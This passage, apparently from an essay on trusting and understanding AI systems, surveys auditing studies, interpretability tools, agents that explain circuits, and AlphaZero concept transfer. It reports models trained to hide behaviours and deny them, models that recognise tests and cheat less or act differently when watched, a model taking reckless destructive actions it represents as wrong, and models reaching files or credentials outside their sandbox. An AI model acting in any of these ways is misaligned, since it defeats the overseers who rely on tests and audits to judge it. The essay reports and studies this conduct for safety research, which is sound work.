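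### How well auditing tools perform

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and then trained them not to confess. The auditor, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

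| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Shifting activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that use the internals helped with one group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. These models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. The model in the 2025 experiment had also learned about its objective from documents, so it may have been one of the easier kinds to audit.

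Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could provide useful evidence without improving the audit. Sometimes the automated auditor hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't distinguish evidence from noise or turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Human specialists might do better, but internal evidence still helps only to the extent that the auditor can interpret it.

*Pando* (2026) points out that an internal tool can also look more useful than it is, because an auditor who succeeds with it may have asked better questions. Its experiments therefore gave every method the same record of questions and answers. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, no internal method did better than prompting. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, some internal methods helped. This is encouraging because auditors most need help when a model's own explanation is unreliable.

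Results also vary with the behaviour that researchers plant. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used models with clinical biases. All three internal tools helped auditors discover a bias about race, but one made a bias about age harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise in ordinary training. The tools' growing track record therefore has the same weakness as a model's, because both come from conditions that may differ from the ones that matter.

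### Internal evidence in pre-release assessments

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool also contributed to this assessment. Its output indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its answer, and the researchers supported the finding with independent methods.

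By June, Anthropic was using internal evidence to help judge specific misconduct. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reported signs in its activations that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Such signs help distinguish misconduct from a mistake. A developer might correct a mistake by giving the model better information, but that would not help if the model already represented the action as wrong.

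The overall risk rating still depended heavily on the models' track record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the new rating. Durán's theory describes this reasoning well, since failures lowered the company's confidence in its models.

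Auditing language models also relies heavily on expert judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for Mythos 5.2, the blogger thezvi called some of the company's risk assessments "a function of vibes", although he thought most of the resulting decisions were good. He wanted to know in advance what result would have changed the rating. Without that information, outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement of its own product, whereas drug companies don't approve their own drugs. Babic and colleagues themselves warn that institutions can abuse people's trust.

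### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which a model that was asked to find obscure facts on the web identified the benchmark the questions came from and decrypted the answers. A model that can recognise tests may also behave differently in them, and even a long record of passed tests would then be little evidence of how it tends to behave in ordinary use.

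Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When peralice added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the model cheated in 7 per cent. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative and come from a single task, as peralice stresses.

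Models don't always behave better in tests, though. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. The models did so 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed in their written reasoning that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming a model is somewhat worse than it looks.

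Written reasoning shows that a model recognized a test only when the model mentions it, so internal evidence could help most in the cases where it doesn't. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured those cases for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the records of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used a separate set of more than 1,800 scenarios to count how often models used files or credentials outside the restricted environment they were supposed to work in.

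| Model | Audits scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness | Scenarios in which it went outside its environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 appears much safer than Mythos 5.1 in the last column, but the middle column suggests that it may only have been better at recognising the test. Opus 5.5 improved almost as much while scoring about the same as Mythos 5.1 for evaluation awareness, so recognition probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the two columns come from different tasks.

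As cheema complains, the scores don't give the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. An intervention could measure both. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic's researchers suppressed a model's internal representations of evaluation and found that the model behaved deceptively more often, and that the increase was bigger than in recent earlier models. This is much more informative than counting how often the representations appear. Suppressing unrelated representations equally strongly as a control would make the result more convincing, since disturbing a network's activations can itself change its behaviour.

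### Why interpretability is not enough by itself

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is not a reliable way to detect deception. Evaluation awareness has led some people to hope that it could be the only reliable way, because a model might behave perfectly in every test but could not so easily disguise its activations. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have this weakness, but interpretability methods are imprecise and leave part of a network's computation unexplained, so researchers who find no sign of deception can't be confident there is none. He recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

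Lindsey and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the gaps in their attribution graphs. Barez and colleagues also doubt that current mechanistic methods are enough to deal with the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. A compact proof would be stronger evidence, but researchers have such proofs only for tiny networks.

Interpretability tools also depend on trust in track records, which they were supposed to replace. A tool that translates activations into text is itself a neural network, and few of its users could explain how it produced a particular sentence. They trust it because it has found planted behaviours before and because other methods have confirmed some of its findings. In Durán's terms, the first reason is a history of success and the second is a form of validation. Anyone who rejects track records altogether would have to reject this evidence too.

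Internal evidence can still add to what auditors know, even though they have to judge the tools that produce it by their track record. People judge microscopes the same way, and they still learn things with them that they couldn't learn with the naked eye. But this means that understanding a mechanism also depends on trusting a record.

### Mechanistic findings as reliability indicators

One could therefore count mechanistic findings among the reliability indicators. Durán might resist this, because he wants indicators to be external to the algorithm. Yet he thinks BenevolentAI deserves more trust than a similar system that merely analyses data, because BenevolentAI's designers built biomedical knowledge into it. Nobody builds such knowledge into a language model by hand. Researchers can test a model's behaviour to find out whether it uses sound medical concepts or superficial patterns, but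 they may also have to examine its internal workings. If designers' knowledge of a system's contents can justify trust, there seems to be little reason to exclude knowledge gained by experiment.

An extra indicator is more useful if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective. Behavioural tests and an internal tool each miss half of these, and neither raises false alarms.

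| Checks a model has passed | Models that pass | Passing models with a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests only | 950 | 50 (5.3%) |
| Both, if their misses are unrelated | 925 | 25 (2.7%) |
| Both, if they miss the same models | 950 | 50 (5.3%) |

In the last row, the internal tool is as accurate as in the row above but adds nothing. *Pando* suggests that some internal methods can succeed where a model's own explanations mislead people. AuditBench is less encouraging, since internal tools helped least with the models trained most strongly not to confess, and often made audits of them worse. Auditors would need to know how many planted behaviours each method misses, and which ones.

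Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent system that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system isn't enough to trust it. The example also shows that one well-supported fact about a mechanism can justify distrust, even if the system's overall record is good. Failing to find such a fact in a language model is much weaker grounds for trust, for the reason Nanda gives.

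On this combined view, not everyone who relies on an audit needs to understand the mechanism. A regulator who receives a finding about evaluation awareness needs to know how often findings of that kind have been right, and whether someone other than the developer has checked this one. The auditors also need to understand the mechanism, because they use such findings to choose the next test, as with the medical system that recognised examination questions by their style.

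## Explanations produced by machines: who understands them

The auditor in AuditBench was a language model. Language models also explain the parts of other networks, and they have written far more explanations than anyone will read. If those explanations are good, somebody should understand the networks better, but it isn't obvious who.

### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large-scale attempt to do this, now mainly of historical interest. The researchers used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to explain every MLP neuron in the largest version of GPT-2. They repeated three steps for each neuron.

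1. **Explain.** GPT-4 received some texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. InfoQ (2023) gives the example "find phrases related to community".
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 received the description without the activations and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a text.
3. **Score.** The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. A perfect match scored 1.

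Suppose a neuron responds to films and to judges, but GPT-4 has described it as responding to films (the activations are invented).

| Token | The | film | opened | and | the | judge | resigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.76. If the text had ended after "opened", the correlation would have been 1, although the description would still have missed half of what the neuron does.

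OpenAI's post of the same title reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, though its scores improved when it looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt.

Even a high score showed only that, by GPT-4's own simulation, the description covered most of the cases in which the neuron was highly active. It didn't show what the neuron contributed to the output. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The description "activates on full stops" would score equally well in both cases. OpenAI also warned that the descriptions were correlational and could fail on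 unfamiliar kinds of text. Heap and colleagues' later results with random transformers are a further reason to doubt automatic scores.

### Agents that run experiments

More recent systems can test their explanations using agents, which are language models that run code and choose their next step from the results. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. Researchers had derived these transformers from short programs, so they knew what every component did.

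One network reads a series of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The agent knew which components belonged to the circuit and saw a few examples of inputs and outputs. It had to work out what each component did and what the whole network computed. For each component, it recorded observations, proposed a role and designed an intervention to test the proposal. If the result counted against the proposal, it tried again, up to three times.

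Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers.

| Model running the agent | Component roles classified correctly | Tasks identified correctly | Code that ran without errors | Correct descriptions in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
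| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |

The best overall results are impressive, but success on the small networks poorly predicted success on Llama. Gemini identified the most tasks on the small networks but got seven of Llama's ten components wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. The small circuits have only about two components each, so there are fewer ways to make this mistake.

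Testing was the weakest part of the process. The models' first hypotheses usually followed from their observations, but some tests did not address the whole hypothesis, and others failed because of programming errors. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without requiring it to follow these steps. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it never loaded the network, because it could guess the task from the examples. A correct description of what a network computes is therefore no evidence that the agent has found out how the network computes it.

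Guessing is an even greater problem with famous circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six published circuits, including the one that chooses between "Mary" and "John". Its explanations often agreed with the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude directly about the "Mary" circuit, it listed the heads' layers, numbers and roles from memory.

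To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed shuffled results in with its experimental results. Performance hardly changed until more than about 70 per cent of the results were shuffled, and then it fell sharply. So the agent was using the evidence, though it may also have been relying on memory. It did no better than a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered at once.

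The published explanations can also be wrong, so an agent graded against them can lose marks for a correct answer. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support the label, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42 per cent of them.

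One proposed test of how heads are grouped doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together and keeps others apart. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping of the "Mary" circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The agent had found some real structure, but less than the experts had. The test doesn't check whether a group's description is correct, so a group of interchangeable heads could still have the wrong label.

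### Understanding what a machine has explained

If agents improve and accurately explain every component in a large network, would anyone then understand the network? Reading even the 307,200 short descriptions from 2023, at one a minute, would take about two and a half years of full-time work, and remembering how the components interact would be harder still.

We can compare the possible answers by asking who could work out a new what-if question and what they would have to consult. For the fraction network, suppose a researcher gives it "c, x, a" but replaces the MLP's activation on "c" with its activation on an "x". The head now averages the marks 1, 1, 0, so the output should be 1, 1, 2/3. Somebody who understands what the MLP and the head do can work this out without running the network.

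One view is that only individuals understand, and that each has to do it for themselves. Alison Hills, whose account appears in Boyd's *Group Understanding* (2019), says that grasping an explanation involves abilities such as following it, putting it in one's own words and drawing conclusions about similar cases. Learning something through testimony, because somebody says so, doesn't guarantee any of these abilities. A manager might believe an agent's report that "the circuit computes a running fraction" without knowing what the patch would do. Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can ever pass on understanding, or only the information needed for it.

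The fraction network supports the second description. A reader can learn what the MLP and the head do from two machine-written sentences, then work out 1, 1, 2/3 without consulting anything else. The sentences supply the information, but the reader has to use it. A reader told only that a neuron "activates on full stops" couldn't work out how switching it off would affect the next word, and would have to go back to the network. On this view, explanations that nobody reads add nothing to anyone's understanding, however accurate they are. That seems correct for individuals, but it doesn't yet show whether the same is true of a research team.

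### Can a team understand together?

Scientists already depend on one another for things they couldn't establish alone. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. He argued that either a person can know the result without having all the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows it.

Boyd asks the same question about understanding. On a deflationary account, a group understands something if and only if most or all of its members do. By that standard, a team doesn't understand a network if most of the team haven't read the explanations of it. On an inflationary account, the group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether its members understand. Boyd's motivating example, from Edwin Hutchins, is the crew of the USS *Palau*, who brought their ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction.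 They had to combine what different people knew, because no one on board knew everything the task required.

The inflationary account faces a difficulty because understanding requires grasping how things fit together, and it is hard to see how a group could do this if no member does. Boyd proposes that a group's grasping can consist in its members depending on one another in the right way.

In the fraction network, for example, one researcher might know only what the MLP does and another only what the head does. The first predicts that the patch will mark the first letter, and the second works out the new averages. Together they get 1, 1, 2/3, which neither could have got alone. Habgood-Coote similarly argues in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour* that a group can know an answer when its members know parts of it, but only if the whole answer is available for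 the group to act on. Two researchers who never spoke would not meet this condition.

In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) thinks it matters whether attributing understanding to a group explains anything that looking at its members would leave out. He emphasises cases where the group behaves systematically but its abilities don't correspond straightforwardly to those of particular members. A team that could reliably predict the effects of interventions across a large circuit might be such a case. Merely having read one of the explanations each would not make a set of people such a group, because they might never combine what they knew.

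This plausibly explains how people could understand a circuit too large for any one of them, but it works less well for machine-written explanations. In the physics collaboration, at least one person presumably understood each part of the experiment, so somebody could answer a question about any part. If an agent has explained 10,000 components and people have read about 200 of the explanations, no person will be able to answer most questions about the components. The team can answer them only by counting the agent as a member or by using it as a tool.

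### Tools and the machines themselves

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External representations and scientific understanding*, defend the use of external aids to understand. They treat modelling as extended cognition, meaning that a person's thinking can take place partly in things outside their head, such as diagrams and computer models. They combine this with a counterfactual theory of explanation, on which explaining something means showing how it would have been different under other conditions. On this view, manipulating a model can give people new understanding of what it represents. Other philosophers go further and say that the process of grasping itself often includes external devices.

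Few people could keep a large attribution graph in mind, but a researcher with the graph on a screen can trace what would happen if one feature were missing. The researcher can reasonably be said to understand the circuit despite needing to look at the graph, just as a mathematician can understand a proof despite needing paper.

If people may use any tool, however, understanding becomes far too easy. Someone who knows nothing about the fraction network could run the patch and read "1, 1, 2/3" off the screen. By that standard, anyone with an open-weight model and a patching program would already understand the model, and circuit researchers would have little left to do.

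One way to exclude this case is to ask whether the person could recognise a wrong answer. If a faulty tool reports 1, 1, 1/3, someone who understands the circuit will notice that the last fraction leaves out one of the two marks, while someone who only reads the screen will accept it. The same test applies to someone who asks an agent about an explanation they haven't read. They understand the answer as far as they can check it against what else they know about the network. Beyond that they are trusting the agent's track record, which would have been a serious mistake with the agent that got seven of Llama's ten components wrong.

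A machine might understand the explanation even if no person does. The agent that explains the network is a better candidate than the network itself. A network can perform a task without access to how it does so, as Haiku's mistaken account of its own addition suggests. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, connects understanding to having the right kind of representations, and judges which kind is right by their practical effects. An agent that represents a component's role and uses the representation to predict the effect of an intervention seems to meet at least the practical part of this standard. Wilkenfeld also considers understanding a cognitive achievement, so the answer depends on whether what the agent does counts as cognition.

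The evidence so far suggests that any understanding the machines have is patchy. Khan and colleagues' agent states in advance what result would support its hypothesis, which answers a what-if question. But if three hypotheses fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the roles of the heads in the "Mary" circuit, but its explanations of those heads didn't perfectly match the published ones. The model resembles the student who can recite the "Nobel Peace" circuit but can't apply it to a new case.

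Better agents may well overcome these faults. We could then say that a machine understands the network, but a regulator deciding whether to allow its use would still need the agent to explain the network. The regulator would then face the same questions about whether to believe the explanation and whether they had understood it.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

People can also learn from a network without reading an explanation of it. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts still emerged in its representations during training. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for concepts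 that human players lack.

To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it considered worse. They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations, and looked for the simplest *v* such that, at every step *t* of the continuation:

*v* · activations(preferred, *t*) ≥ *v* · activations(worse, *t*)

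A direction that satisfies this condition corresponds to something at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the worse one. For concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Most such directions could be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They showed examples of each concept to another AI system and kept the concept only if that system then played similar positions better. They also compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games and kept only concepts containing information found just in AlphaZero's. They had reason to expect such concepts because, in two late layers, AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions than the grandmasters' did.

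Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took the test. They chose moves in positions that exemplified the concepts, saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions for the same concepts. In one published example, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on a weakened king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and moves its pieces to the other side of the board, a slower plan but the only one that keeps White's advantage.

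The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before it. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. This is interesting because people at that level have very little left to learn from ordinary teaching. But there were only four of them, and the study describes no comparison group. They might have improved partly through practice, or might have learned as much from AlphaZero positions chosen without looking at its activations. The test with the other AI system addresses the second possibility only for machines, since examples based on a random direction would not have helped that system.

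The measure was also agreement with AlphaZero's moves, not results in games. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, so agreeing with it more often is good evidence of playing better. However, a player could copy the style of its moves in positions where such moves don't work.

If the improvement is real, the grandmasters understand chess better. They should be able to tell from the board alone whether the queen's retreat would still be right if Black's pieces stood on better squares. But they could not say what AlphaZero would do if a researcher removed the concept's direction from one of its layers, because nobody had taught them about layers or activations. They can predict some of AlphaZero's moves, but this is knowledge about its behaviour, and a player could learn to predict a human opponent without knowing any neuroscience.

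The researchers, by contrast, had the directions and could study how each related to familiar concepts, but they said it was difficult to label them without oversimplifying. They describe the concept behind the queen's retreat only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. OpenAI had raised the same problem in 2023, warning that neurons might represent concepts people have no words for. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may be common. It reports detecting human concepts in the early layers of another chess network with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers.

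For concepts like these, examples may teach people more than a written description would. The method requires learners who can recognise a pattern from a few cases and a reliable way to check their answers. Chess provides both, but a language model's representation of deception, for example, has no equivalent of AlphaZero's preferred move to check students' answers against.
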